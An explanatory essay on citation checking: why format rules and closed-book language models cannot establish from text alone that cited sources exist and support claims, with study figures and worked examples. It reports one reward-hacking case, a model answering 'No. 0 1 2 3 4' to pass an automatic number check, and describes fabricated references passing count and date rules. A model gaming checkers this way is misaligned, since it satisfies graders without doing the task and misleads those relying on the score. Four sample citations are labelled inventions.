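# Can a checker that reads only the text tell whether a model's citations are real and relevant?

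## What a citation check has to establish

Citation checking means finding out whether the sources a text names are real, whether the text describes them correctly, and whether they support the claims attached to them. Editors have always had to do some of this, but language models have made much more of it necessary. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. It can write a reference as it writes any other sentence, word by word, without consulting a source. Many systems now search the web first and link to what they found, but readers can't tell from a link alone whether the page supports the claim.

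People usually ask a model for sources so that they can verify its answer, which is the reason given in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026). In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar purpose for citations in science, which is to connect a claim to its evidence. Another reason is that people like citations. In *Search Arena* (2025), users favoured answers with more of them, and irrelevant citations raised an answer's appeal about as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). This preference may not hold everywhere, since the human judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) preferred fewer but more varied citations in research answers.

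Developers use automatic checkers because they have to grade far more answers than anyone can read, both when testing a model and when training one by rewarding answers that score well. Some checkers are language models used as judges. The cheapest to run are surface checkers, programs whose result depends only on the text of the response.

### Instructions a program can check

IFEval, a test that Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, is a good example of what surface checkers do well. It measures whether a model follows instructions. Human graders were slow and expensive, and a model acting as judge might be biased or wrong, so they used only instructions that a short program can verify. These include instructions like "write 450 to 500 words" but not "write with a funny tone", which has no clear standard. They collected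 25 types of such instruction (use a keyword at least so many times, avoid commas, finish with an exact phrase) and wrote 541 prompts around them.

Even here, a naive program can make mistakes. If a model is told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and puts the sentence in bold, the program fails to find it because of the asterisks. Zhou and colleagues added a looser score that repeats the check after removing such marks and the first or last line, but warned that it would pass some real failures. These mistakes are about the text, though, so a programmer can fix them by looking at it.

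These checks spread quickly. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that by 2025 IFEval was the most popular test of its kind, and that even some very small models scored above 80%. They introduced IFBench, a harder set of 58 new constraints, and also used such checking programs as a training reward. The model produces many answers, the program scores each one, and training makes the passing answers more likely. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) lists a version for French, Japanese and Spanish and adds one for Chinese and English with images.

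Such a program doesn't check anything it has no rule for. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. The model DeepSeek V4 Pro had to answer a request and include exactly five numbers. It replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and got full credit. Judges who looked at the answer itself gave it 2 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the same model's answer when the numbers weren't required.

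"Cite at least five sources" is an instruction of exactly this type.

### One paper, four citations

In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write short papers on 42 topics and asked for "at least 5 scholarly resources" in every paper (*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, 2023). A program that counts references would have passed 71% of the GPT-3.5 papers and all of the GPT-4 papers.

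They then searched for all 636 references on Google Scholar, PubMed (the main index of biomedical papers), publishers' sites and several other places. When a work seemed not to exist, they went through the journal issue where it should have been. Of GPT-3.5's 222 references, 55% were to works that do not exist, as were 18% of GPT-4's 414. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained a substantive error, most often in a date, volume or page number. All the references, real or not, followed the same standard academic style, with the same small formatting slips in both groups, so correct formatting was no evidence that a work existed.

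Both models are long out of date. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) asked a newer system 350 questions about orthopaedic guidelines in February and March 2026, with web search available. They classed 7.13% of its 2,736 references as fabricated and found only 49.34% correct in every field. The prompts and subject differ from those used in 2023, so the drop from 18% does not reliably measure progress.

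Walters and Wilder's paper also makes a convenient specimen. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about machine-written references, and suppose its answer contains one of these:

- The sound citation. "In a 2023 test, more than half of the references GPT-3.5 produced did not exist." Source: Walters and Wilder's paper under its real title, with both authors, the year 2023, the journal *Scientific Reports* and the volume, 13(1), in the same format as the two false references below.
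- The misattributed citation. "Asking ChatGPT to check its own references removes most of the fabricated ones." Source: the same paper, with the same correct details.
- The false-title citation (INVENTED TITLE, real authors). The claim is that of the sound citation. Source: Walters, W. H., & Wilder, E. I. (2023). Phantom reading lists: What first-year composition students inherit from chatbots. *Scientific Reports*, 13(1).
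- The wholly invented citation (INVENTED AUTHORS AND TITLE). The claim is again that of the sound citation. Source: Tarnholt, R. J., & Ekwueme-Lisle, S. (2023). A census of absent sources in chatbot-written coursework. *Scientific Reports*, 13(1).

All four references name real journals. This is typical, since ChatGPT made up the journal in only 2% of the cases where it made up an article. None of the four includes a link, which is also typical. A program that counts references and checks their format has no basis for telling them apart, and neither does a reader who looks only at the reference list.

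### Four questions

The check must first establish that the cited work, page or court case exists. If it doesn't, the citation is fabricated and there is nothing further to check. This step needs a rule for near misses. Walters and Wilder counted a work as real if they found one that matched, or nearly matched, in both title and authors. By that rule, the false-title citation is fabricated even if its authors are real. A working identifier doesn't prove that the cited work exists. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o attached DOIs (permanent codes that publishers register for articles) to 33 invented references, and 21 of those codes worked but led to unrelated articles. Bernstein and colleagues counted studies missing from PubMed as fabricated, but some real work isn't in PubMed, so a failed search isn't proof of fabrication. When a search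 neither confirms nor refutes a citation, the right verdict is "unverifiable".

Metadata is accurate when the author, title, year, venue and identifier are those of the cited work. In Bernstein and colleagues' sample, the PubMed number was wrong most often (37.28% of references) and the year least often (7.24%). Some of these errors are a misplaced digit. Others are titles blended from two similar studies, which makes it hard to tell which real work the citation refers to. *CiteCheck* (2026) uses three labels: exact, minor (a real publication with some wrong details) and major (no real publication similar enough). But there is no agreed line between wrong details and fabrication. In *HALLMARK*, a test of citation checkers, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) found that the top-ranked checker changed depending on whether a real paper with wrong details counted as a "hallucination". *Do AI chatbots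 find what experts would?* (2026) separates three kinds of error under that word: wrong details, references that lead to no real publication, and real sources credited with content they don't contain. Any single "hallucination rate" should be read with care, both because it may cover different errors and because reported rates of outright fabrication run from 18% to 95%, depending on the model and how it is asked (*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, 2026).

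A citation can be real and relevant but still useless, as the misattributed one is, because the source must also state or imply the claim. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned this requirement into a test that people can apply. They ask whether an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the source passage and *s* is the claim. An ordinary reader of Walters and Wilder's paper would not agree that, according to them, ChatGPT removes its own fabrications when asked, because they report that it often answers wrongly when asked to verify a reference.

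Checking whether a source supports a claim takes more than matching words. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a chatbot's remark about the musician George Harrison, "he was 25 years old". The reader has to work out from the conversation that "he" is Harrison and that the remark refers to his age when his first solo album was released. The source never mentions his age, but it supports the claim because it dates his birth to February 1943 and the album's release to November 1968. A source can also share a claim's vocabulary without supporting it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes legal citations in which the case and page number are real and the subject matter overlaps, but the court's opinion does not support the proposition.

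A citation can also support a claim only partly. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) used a language model to judge 3,342 citations from the model DeepSeek-V4, all of which led to real papers. It rated 41.2% as supporting the claim, 45.8% as partly supporting it and 13.1% as citing the wrong paper. These are rough estimates because the judge saw only titles and abstracts, but partial support was common enough that a yes-or-no verdict would misdescribe many citations.

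Finally, a citation check has to establish pertinence, which means that the source is appropriate for the question as well as containing a sentence that matches. *Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature* measured this separately in 2023. Of 610 references on kidney medicine, 378 existed, and 60.3% of those were relevant to the topic, which leaves a little over a third of the original list. In the sound citation above, Walters and Wilder's paper supports the sentence about GPT-3.5, but it would fail on pertinence if the user had asked how often ChatGPT invents references in 2026. It would also be a weak source for an earlier finding that 64% of ChatGPT's radiology references were fabricated, because it repeats that figure from other researchers, whom a careful writer would cite instead.

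Many checkers establish much less than this. *CiteCheck* and *HALLMARK* cover existence and metadata, but not whether the cited work supports the claim. Bernstein and colleagues also left out support, so they call their 49.34% an upper bound on the share of references that are reliable.

### Support is not truth

None of the four questions is about whether the claim is true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately excluded truth from their test and treated source quality as something to measure separately.

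A citation check and a fact check can give different results. The citation with the false title and the wholly invented one are both attached to a true claim, that more than half of GPT-3.5's references in that test did not exist. A fact-checker who looked only at the claim would pass them both. A correct citation can also support a baseless claim. Five of the "literature reviews" ChatGPT wrote for Walters and Wilder took the form of empirical studies, with made-up methods and results, and one even had made-up regression coefficients. If someone had published that one, a later author could cite it for its coefficients with every detail of the reference correct and full support in the text, but the coefficients would still be invented.

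Fang and colleagues describe a short 1980 letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. Google Scholar lists more than 1,700 citations of it, many in support of the much broader claim that opioids are not addictive. In 2017 Leung and colleagues showed that fewer than 20% of the citing works mentioned the restriction to hospitals. The letter exists and anyone can find it, but its evidence is too narrow to support the broader claim. A support check can catch this without settling how addictive opioids are.

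### Counting a checker's mistakes

A checker makes two kinds of mistake, and they need separate numbers. Its detection rate *D* is the share of bad citations that it flags. Its false-positive rate *F* is the share of good citations that it wrongly flags. Neither tells a user how far to trust a flag, because that also depends on the base rate *b*, the share of bad citations among all those checked. The share of flags that are right, the precision, is

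precision = *b*·*D* / (*b*·*D* + (1 − *b*)·*F*)

The top line counts the bad citations that the checker catches. The bottom line adds the good ones it flags by mistake.

Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, judging references from memory, flagged 83.7% of bad references (*D* = 0.837) and 41.1% of good ones (*F* = 0.411). They take 2% as a realistic rate of bad references in papers submitted to a conference. At that rate, 20 of every 1,000 references are bad. The model would flag about 17 of those and about 403 of the 980 good ones, so about 4% of its flags would be right.

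The same model would look quite respectable on a worse pile of references. At the other end of the scale is the published biomedical literature, for which CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives the result of a 2026 audit in *The Lancet*: 4,046 probable fakes among 97.1 million references, or about one in 24,000. (Counted by paper, the problem looks bigger. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) has the audit's figure in its title.) Putting these base rates into the formula, with *D* and *F* held fixed, gives:

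| References checked | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 in 2023 (Walters and Wilder) | 55% | 71% |
| GPT-4 in 2023 (Walters and Wilder) | 18% | 31% |
| ChatGPT-5 in 2026 (Bernstein and colleagues) | 7.13% | 14% |
| Conference submissions (Kim and colleagues) | 2% | 4% |
| Published biomedical papers (CIDRAP) | about 0.004% | under 0.01% |

The table is only an illustration, because *D* and *F* come from a test that mostly used deliberately altered references to machine-learning papers, and both would probably change on other material. "Bad" also has to mean the same thing in all three quantities. If it includes wrong details as well as fabrication, GPT-4's base rate in 2023 rises from 18% to about 38%.

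At low base rates, precision depends almost entirely on *F*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most precise of the independent checkers that Kim and colleagues tested, wrongly flagged only 5% of good references, which raises precision at a 2% base rate to about 16%. It also missed more than half of the bad ones. With about five false alarms for every bad reference caught, a flag is only a reason to check the reference. *CiteAnchor* (2026) reports that the AI conferences ICLR and NeurIPS passed the references that their automatic checks flagged in 2026 to human reviewers.

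## What rules applied to the text alone can detect

The simplest surface checkers apply a list of rules. They find the references in an answer, count them, and test the parts of each one.

The program finds references by searching for patterns, a simple one being an opening bracket, a capitalised word, a comma, four digits and a closing bracket. This matches "(Smith, 2023)", but it also matches "(Paris, 2023)", and it misses "a paper that Smith published in 2023". Programmers can avoid most of these mistakes by asking the model for a reference list in a fixed format, which a program can easily split into authors, year, title and journal.

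A program can then count the references easily, but someone has to decide what counts as a new one. Unless the program removes duplicates, it will count one paper cited five times as five sources.

### Testing identifiers and fields

A DOI consists of "10.", a number for the organisation that registered it, a slash, and a suffix that organisation chose. Crossref, an agency that registers DOIs for publishers, recommends searching for them with a pattern of "10.", four to nine digits, a slash, then letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. According to Crossref's *DOIs and matching regular expressions*, this pattern matched 74.4 million of the 74.9 million DOIs Crossref had seen by 2015. The other half million are valid but don't fit, mostly because publishers designed them in the early days of the system. Each pattern added to catch them also lets in more strings that aren't DOIs. The recommended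 pattern can also match the full stop at the end of a sentence as part of the DOI.

Wikipedia's citation templates are stricter. According to Wikipedia's *Category:CS1 errors*, the number after "10." must be between 1000 and 49999 and must not be 5555, which is a test code. If an agency issues a higher number, the rule will flag real DOIs until someone edits it. An invented DOI can easily satisfy these rules. Kim and colleagues give 10.9999/nips2024.1847 as an example of a fabricated DOI, and it fits both Crossref's pattern and Wikipedia's range.

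The numbers that the preprint archive arXiv gives to papers contain a date, which a program can also check. Since April 2007 they have started with two digits for the year and two for the month, followed by a dot and a sequence number, which had four digits until the end of 2014 and has had five since. A program can therefore reject a thirteenth month, a month that hasn't come yet, or a four-digit sequence number from 2016. But the sequence numbers start at 1 each month and run upwards, so most invented ones belong to a real paper, probably on another subject. In October 2014, for example, arXiv received 8,871 papers, which used almost nine in ten of the possible four-digit numbers.

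A program can check that a web address has a domain name and no stray spaces, but almost any invented page name passes these checks.

Kim and colleagues' checks on the other fields flag years in the future or before 1900, stock names such as "John Doe", author names of a single word, names with digits attached ("Smith2") and author fields that contain only initials. These rules catch leftovers from a template, but they would also flag Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) and anything by Plato. A rule against missing fields can wrongly flag even more references. Only 46% of the genuine references in their test have a DOI, so requiring one would flag more than half of them.

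### Check digits

Books have an identifier with a built-in test. The last digit of a 13-digit ISBN depends on the other 12, and the *ISBN International Users Manual* (2018) explains how to calculate it. Multiply the first 12 digits alternately by 1 and 3, and add up the results. The last digit is whatever brings the total to a multiple of 10. For the manual's example, 978-92-95055-12-4, the sum is

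9 + 21 + 8 + 27 + 2 + 27 + 5 + 0 + 5 + 15 + 1 + 6 = 126

and the next multiple of 10 is 130, so the last digit has to be 4.

This catches every mistake in a single digit, because changing one digit never changes the total by a multiple of 10. It misses some swaps, because exchanging two neighbouring digits changes the total by twice the difference between them, which is 10 if they differ by 5. For example, the number would still pass if someone typed the "50" in the example as "05".

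The check-digit test is weaker against invented ISBNs than against typing errors. For any first 12 digits, only one of the ten possible last digits is correct, so a random last digit passes one time in ten. A model can also give the ISBN of a different, real book, which will pass the test.

An ISBN that fails the checksum test, though, definitely has something wrong with it. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* reports that the editors' guide lists invalid ISBN checksums as a sign of made-up references. The guide also lists the placeholder codes that ChatGPT has sometimes left behind since February 2025 when trying to add a link. Those codes are good evidence that a chatbot wrote the text, but they don't show whether the source is real.

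So rules like these can detect errors in some citations, but they can't confirm that any citation is real and relevant. An error also doesn't prove that the cited work is made up. A wrong check digit shows that an ISBN is invalid, but the book may well exist. A malformed DOI may also belong to a real article, since even the reference data that publishers supply contain broken DOIs for real articles.

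Citations that rules can prove bad also seem to be rare in practice. Kim and colleagues tested 14 types of error and describe only two, placeholder authors and future dates, as needing no lookup. These account for 71 of the 606 bad references in one of their public sets, but only because they built the set to contain similar numbers of each type. They also classified 72 bad references from published papers, and none fell into either category. The largest group, with 40 references, was entirely invented works with realistic details. Some of the 72 may still have contained placeholders, because they classified a reference with several faults under the one hardest to detect. Authors and reviewers may also have removed the obvious cases before publication. Still, it's not surprising that simple pre-screening, even with a live DOI lookup, raised detection by only about 5 percentage points overall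 and 18 on the easiest errors.

### The four example citations

The four citations from the previous section, one sound and three bad, give the following results:

| Rule | Sound | Misattributed | False title | Wholly invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the reference pattern | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Has authors, year, title, journal and volume | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Has a page or article number | no | no | no | no |
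| Year between 1900 and 2026 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Placeholder authors | no | no | no | no |
| DOI, link or ISBN to test | none | none | none | none |
| Number of authors | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words in the title | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

A programmer could write a strict rule that rejects all four citations for the missing article number, or a lenient one that accepts them all. The citations differ only in title length, and many real papers have eight-word titles.

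A rule could separate them, but not for a good reason. If the pattern for surnames allowed only plain letters, it would flag the wholly invented citation because of the hyphen in "Ekwueme-Lisle", but it would also flag every real author with a hyphenated name.

The sound citation and the misattributed one have identical references, so no rule about references can tell them apart. A program that judged relevance by the words a claim shares with the paper's title would favor the false claim here. That claim, that asking ChatGPT to check its own references removes most of the fabricated ones, shares "ChatGPT" with the title, and "fabricated" nearly matches the title's "fabrication". The true claim, that more than half of GPT-3.5's references did not exist, shares no significant word with the title.

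### Why the text alone cannot settle existence

One might hope that these are just bad rules, and that a cleverer programmer could find better ones. There is a general argument against this:

1. A surface checker's verdict is a function of the text. If two texts are identical, the verdicts are identical.
2. Whether a source exists is a fact about journals, libraries and websites. A model could write the same text whichever way that fact turned out.
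3. So the verdict on that text would be the same whether or not the source exists.

The false-title citation would be correct if Walters and Wilder had published a paper called "Phantom reading lists" in *Scientific Reports* in 2023. Its text would be the same, so a surface checker would have to give the same verdict whether or not the paper existed, and would be wrong in one of the two cases.

The same text could be written whether or not the citation is correct, except in some cases where rules can prove it wrong. Nobody has yet published a paper in 2030, and no agency can have issued an ISBN with the wrong check digit, so a citation containing either must be incorrect. Rules can't prove from the text alone that a cited paper exists, because no string of characters guarantees that it does.

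The argument applies only to rules that someone could write without consulting a catalogue. A program that contained a list of every paper ever published could check citations from the text alone, and it would usually be right. But I think this program still relies on lookups, which happened when the list was compiled. If the literature had been different, the list would have been different too, and the verdict depends on the list. A language model falls in between, because its training may have left it with something like a partial and unreliable list.

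Ordinary rules could also do better than chance without any such list if real and invented references tend to look different. If invented references had shorter titles, for example, a rule about title length would catch more of them than random guessing would. Such a rule would track existence only indirectly, through this statistical difference, so the size of the difference would limit its accuracy.

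### How much a statistical difference can help

This can be made exact. Call everything that the rules measure about a reference its features: the number of authors, the length of the title, whether there is a DOI, and so on. Let *R*(*x*) be the share of real references that have a particular combination of features *x*, and let *I*(*x*) be the share of invented references that have it. The total variation distance between the two groups is

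TV = ½ · Σ |*I*(*x*) − *R*(*x*)|

where the sum runs over all possible combinations. It is 0 if the two groups have exactly the same mix of features, and 1 if no combination ever occurs in both.

The same number has another meaning. Pick any set of combinations, and compare the share of invented references that fall into the set with the share of real ones that do. The total variation distance is the largest gap that any choice of set can produce. But a surface checker is just such a choice, since it flags some combinations and passes the rest. The share of invented references in its set is its detection rate *D* (counting only invented references as bad), and the share of real references in it is its false-positive rate *F*. Therefore

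*D* − *F* ≤ TV

The best possible rule flags every combination of features that is more common among invented references than among real ones, and it reaches this limit exactly. To do better, a programmer would have to measure a new feature.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that 98% of real references and 95% of invented ones pass a set of format rules. Then *D* is 5%, *F* is 2%, and the gap between them is 3 percentage points. In a set of 1,000 references, 2% of them invented, the rules flag 1 of the 20 invented references and about 20 of the 980 real ones, so only about 5% of the flags are right. A pass is even less informative, because 19 of the roughly 979 references that pass are invented, which is 1.9% instead of the original 2%.

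Flags can be reliable even when the distance is small. If a rule flags only impossible dates, *F* is zero and every flag is right. But *D* then can't exceed the distance, so the rule will rarely flag anything.

Real and invented references differ in some measurable ways. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) compared verified and invented references from ten models and found that the invented ones had fewer authors on average, 1.81 against 2.07. The study also trained classifiers to predict which references were invented from the bibliographic text alone, and estimated that using one as a first filter could save 40–60% of database lookups. That would help decide what to look up first, but it wouldn't justify rejecting a reference, since the average author counts are so close that references with one or two authors must be common in both groups.

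Kim and colleagues tried something similar on their own test set. They trained a simple classifier on eight features, including the number of authors, the year, the length of the title and whether there was a DOI. It was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 54.2% for calling every reference bad. The gap between *D* and *F* was therefore between 10 and 24 points, depending on how the mistakes were split between good and bad references. That is better than in my made-up case but still far from usable. The result may not carry over to other material, because most of the bad references were deliberate alterations. A more flexible classifier might also have done better.

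### Why invented references look real

We should expect a model's invented references to look much like real ones, because its training text includes an enormous number of real references. These all follow the same form, so the model learns where the initials go, how long titles tend to be and which journals publish on kidney disease. But the title of any particular paper may appear in the training text only a few times, or never.

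When such a model has to cite something and can't reproduce the details of a suitable paper, it fills in a typical title, typical surnames and a plausible journal. Format rules test for these same regularities, so a model that has learned to write real references well will also write invented ones that pass.

Training makes the model's references as a whole more like real ones, but the limit above depends only on the invented references. If a share *r* of the model's references are invented, and the rest have the same mix of features as real references in general, then the distance between invented and real references is 1/*r* times the distance between the model's whole output and real references. Walters and Wilder found that 18% of GPT-4's references were invented, which would make this factor about 5.6. The model's output could therefore match real references almost perfectly overall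 while the invented ones were still somewhat odd, for instance by having too few co-authors. So training gives us a reason to expect a small distance between invented and real references, but it doesn't guarantee one.

### Well-formed references that nobody could find

The clearest demonstration that form and existence can come apart is from March 2026. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, gave 144 questions from six broad fields to four models: Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-14B. Each model had to write a short academic text with a structured reference list, without using search. The researchers repeated every question under five sets of instructions:

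- a plain request for one paragraph with five citations;
- the same request, but with all sources from a given range of years, usually a recent one;
- a request for a survey of the literature with eight citations;
- the plain request, with an instruction not to claim access to memorised training documents;
- all of these constraints together, with eight citations.

This produced 17,443 citations. A program then searched for each one in two large databases, Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and scored the closest match, with the title making up 60% of the score. It classed a citation as real if the score was high, fabricated if the score was low or there was no match, and unresolved if the score was in between.

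The references stayed well formed throughout, but in no combination of model and instructions could the program confirm more than 47.5% of them. That best result was Claude Sonnet's, on the literature survey. The restriction on years shows the problem most clearly, because it is a rule that a surface checker can test perfectly well:

| Model | Citations per answer (5 requested) | Outside the given years | Confirmed, no restriction | Confirmed, years restricted |
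|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 5.00 | 1.5% | 38.1% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o | 5.00 | 0.1% | 23.5% | 1.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 5.01 | 2.6% | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 4.99 | 1.5% | 9.0% | 1.4% |

The first two columns of figures are for the restricted version. GPT-4o gave the right number of citations, and 99.9% of them had a date in the right range, but the program could confirm fewer than one in fifty. A developer who used the count and date rules as a training reward would still have given GPT-4o nearly full marks.

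Zhao and colleagues read through the failures and found references whose parts each looked fine separately, as one would expect from a model that has learned the form of a citation. Some references paired a well-known journal or conference with a title it had never published. Others listed surnames from the right field as coauthors of a paper those people had never written together, or had a title that was almost a paraphrase of a real one.

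The other references weren't necessarily all invented. The program left between 36% and 61% of citations unresolved, depending on the model and the instructions. The researchers checked 100 citations by hand. Of the 35 unresolved ones in that sample, they judged 16 to be fabricated and 4 to be real, and couldn't settle the other 15. If those proportions held for all unresolved citations, the best existence rate would rise from 47.5% to about 52%. Some citations the program labelled fabricated may also be real, since neither database covers everything.

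The models are also old, and two of them are small. They had to work without search, so the share of their citations that exist is weak evidence about current systems that look for sources before answering. Zhao and colleagues didn't check whether the works they found supported the claims, so some of the confirmed citations may be misattributed.

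## What a language model can judge from memory

A language model without a search tool can also act as a checker. It reads the same text as a program with format rules, but its verdict also depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted to fit a huge body of text. If Walters and Wilder's paper appeared often in the training text, the model may be able to name its authors from its title.

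The general argument against surface checkers therefore applies only partly to a closed-book checker. A paper published after training ends can't affect the model's weights, so the model's verdict on a citation to it would be the same if the paper didn't exist. For an older paper, the verdict can depend on whether the paper exists, but only if the training text contains some trace of it.

The titles of famous papers appear in thousands of reference lists, usually next to the same names, and each repetition makes a model more likely to reproduce the title and names together. An obscure paper may appear in the training text once or not at all. Recent papers are also rare there, even if they came out before training ended, because few people had cited them yet. The developers of most large models don't publish their training text, so outsiders can only find out what a model covers by testing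 it.

### Unfamiliar and invented

Suppose that a checker flags every reference it doesn't recognise. Let *k* be the share of real references that it recognises, and *e* the share of invented ones that it "recognises" by mistake, because they resemble something real. Then

*D* = 1 − *e* and *F* = 1 − *k*

so the false-positive rate is simply the share of real references that the model doesn't know.

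Suppose, for illustration, that 18% of the references are invented and that *e* is 10%. About 80% of the model's flags are right in a field where it recognises 95% of the real papers, but only about 20% are right where it recognises 20% of them, which is hardly better than picking references at random. Recent papers can cause the same problem as obscure ones. In Kim and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 76% on newer papers.

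A more careful checker would treat a reference it doesn't recognise as unverifiable. It could still flag references that conflict with its memory, such as a well-known title attached to the wrong authors. Such a conflict is better evidence of an error than a failure to recognise the reference, although the memory may be wrong.

Memory is probably even less reliable for judging whether a paper supports the claim it is cited for. To catch the misattributed example citation, a model would have to recall that Walters and Wilder reported that ChatGPT gave wrong answers when asked to verify a reference. Other authors repeat a paper's title whenever they cite it, but they rarely repeat a detail like that.

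### Asking who wrote it

One way to get more out of a model's memory is to ask the same question several times. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tried this on models of that year. They borrowed the idea from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. The procedure has three steps:

1. Give the model only the title and ask who wrote the work. Do this three times, each time in a fresh session, so that one answer can't influence the next.
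2. Ask the same model how far each pair of author lists overlaps, from 0 to 100%. An answer without a list of authors counts as no overlap.
3. Average the results. A high average suggests that the work is real, and a low one that it is invented.

They compared this with asking the model directly, ten times, whether the work exists and counting the yes answers. In their example, the model answered yes when asked directly whether "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" exists, but it named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai as the authors in one session and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

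In the test, six models each produced 1,000 titles on computer science topics, and a title counted as real if a Bing search for it in quotation marks returned any results. Four experts checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each expert's judgments matched the Bing results for at least 99 of them. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, and the other models invented more.

Agrawal and colleagues scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real title gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invented one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. With GPT-4, the indirect questions about authorship reached 0.878 and the best direct question 0.887, so asking indirectly had no advantage. Indirect questions did better than direct ones with ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Combining the two worked best for every model, but no method worked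 well on the smaller models.

These results suggest that a model's weights often contain enough information for it to recognize that a title it has just written is invented. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that developers might reduce fabrication by changing how models generate text, perhaps without changing their training.

### When the answers agree and are wrong

The method measures how concentrated the model's answers are. If the model gives author list *i* with probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, then two separate answers match with probability

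Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub>²

If a model gives one list 90% of the time, the chance that two independent answers match is at least 81%, ignoring partial overlaps. If ten lists are equally likely, the chance is 10%. This chance doesn't depend on which list is correct, or on whether any of them is.

An invented title can therefore pass if it strongly suggests particular authors. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. When asked three times who wrote it, GPT-4 always named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. Similarly, two of three answers attributed an invented title about exploratory data analysis to John Tukey, who wrote the classic book on the subject.

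The method can also fail on real works. A model may have seen a title often enough in training to reproduce it, but not the authors' names. Its answers about who wrote the work will then vary as they would for an invented title.

Agrawal and colleagues' procedure also ignores the authors given in the citation. It compares the model's answers only with one another, so a real title with invented authors would pass. A developer could fix this by also comparing the answers with the citation, but questions about authorship still wouldn't catch the misattributed example citation.

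The test also favoured the method because the model had just produced the real titles itself, so nearly all of them must have been in its training text. A bibliography from somewhere else would contain real works that were not in the model's training text, and it would probably give inconsistent answers about those too. This may partly explain why GPT-4 looks so good here while the much newer GPT-5.1 did poorly in Kim and colleagues' test, although the two studies also used different questions and measures.

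Agrawal and colleagues didn't recommend their method for practical use. They called it "only partially reliable and impractically expensive", and said a publication index would work better for anyone who only wanted to catch invented references.

### What correct examples leave open

More training on real references may not stop a model from confusing unfamiliar references with invented ones. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a mathematical version of this problem.

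Karbasi and colleagues start with a numbered list of possible statements, which may be infinite, and a numbered list of possible worlds. In each world, some statements are correct and the rest are wrong. One world, *K*, is the actual one, but the detector has no direct way to find out which. It receives statements that are correct in *K*, one at a time and in any order, and every such statement turns up eventually. It can also check whether a statement is correct in any possible world, and whether the language model would produce it. After each example, the detector guesses whether the model ever produces a statement that is wrong in *K*. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on. They allow the detector unlimited computing power and assume that the examples contain no mistakes.

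They proved that a detector can succeed if and only if the same examples are enough to work out which world is the actual one. E. Mark Gold studied the problem of working out the actual world in 1967, and Dana Angluin later showed that it can be solved only for a limited range of collections.

The first half of the proof is that anyone who can identify *K* can test the model's statements against it. The second half uses the detector to identify *K*. For each candidate world in turn, the detector is given the statements that are correct in that world, as if a language model had produced them. If any of them is wrong in *K*, the detector will eventually report it. If the candidate leaves out a statement that is correct in *K*, an example will eventually reveal the omission. The first candidate to pass both tests is *K*, or an exact copy of it.

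A case with references shows why correct examples may not be enough. Suppose all possible references are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model could cite any of them. Either all of them are real, or only the first *n* are, for some unknown *n*.

1. Show the detector references 1, 2, 3 and so on. All of them may be real, so at some point it has to guess that the model doesn't hallucinate.
2. Stop there, at reference *m*, and keep repeating the references already shown. Now it may be that only the first *m* are real, so the detector eventually has to guess that the model does hallucinate.
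3. Carry on with reference *m* + 1 until the detector switches back, and then repeat from step 2.

The detector will switch forever, even though every reference turns out to be real. (Karbasi and colleagues' own example doesn't work. Each of their worlds consists of the multiples of some number, but a detector can find that number by taking the greatest common divisor of the examples.)

### What labelled errors add

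The difficulty disappears if the detector also receives wrong statements labeled as wrong. It then only has to report a hallucination if the model produces any statement on the list of errors so far. If the model makes mistakes, one of them will eventually appear on the list, so this rule works for every collection of worlds.

But this proof depends entirely on the labels. The detector never generalises from the errors on its list to new ones, and the theorem sets no limit on how long it may have to wait until the list includes the error it needs. Karbasi and colleagues see the result as support for training with human feedback. They leave open how many labels a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong.

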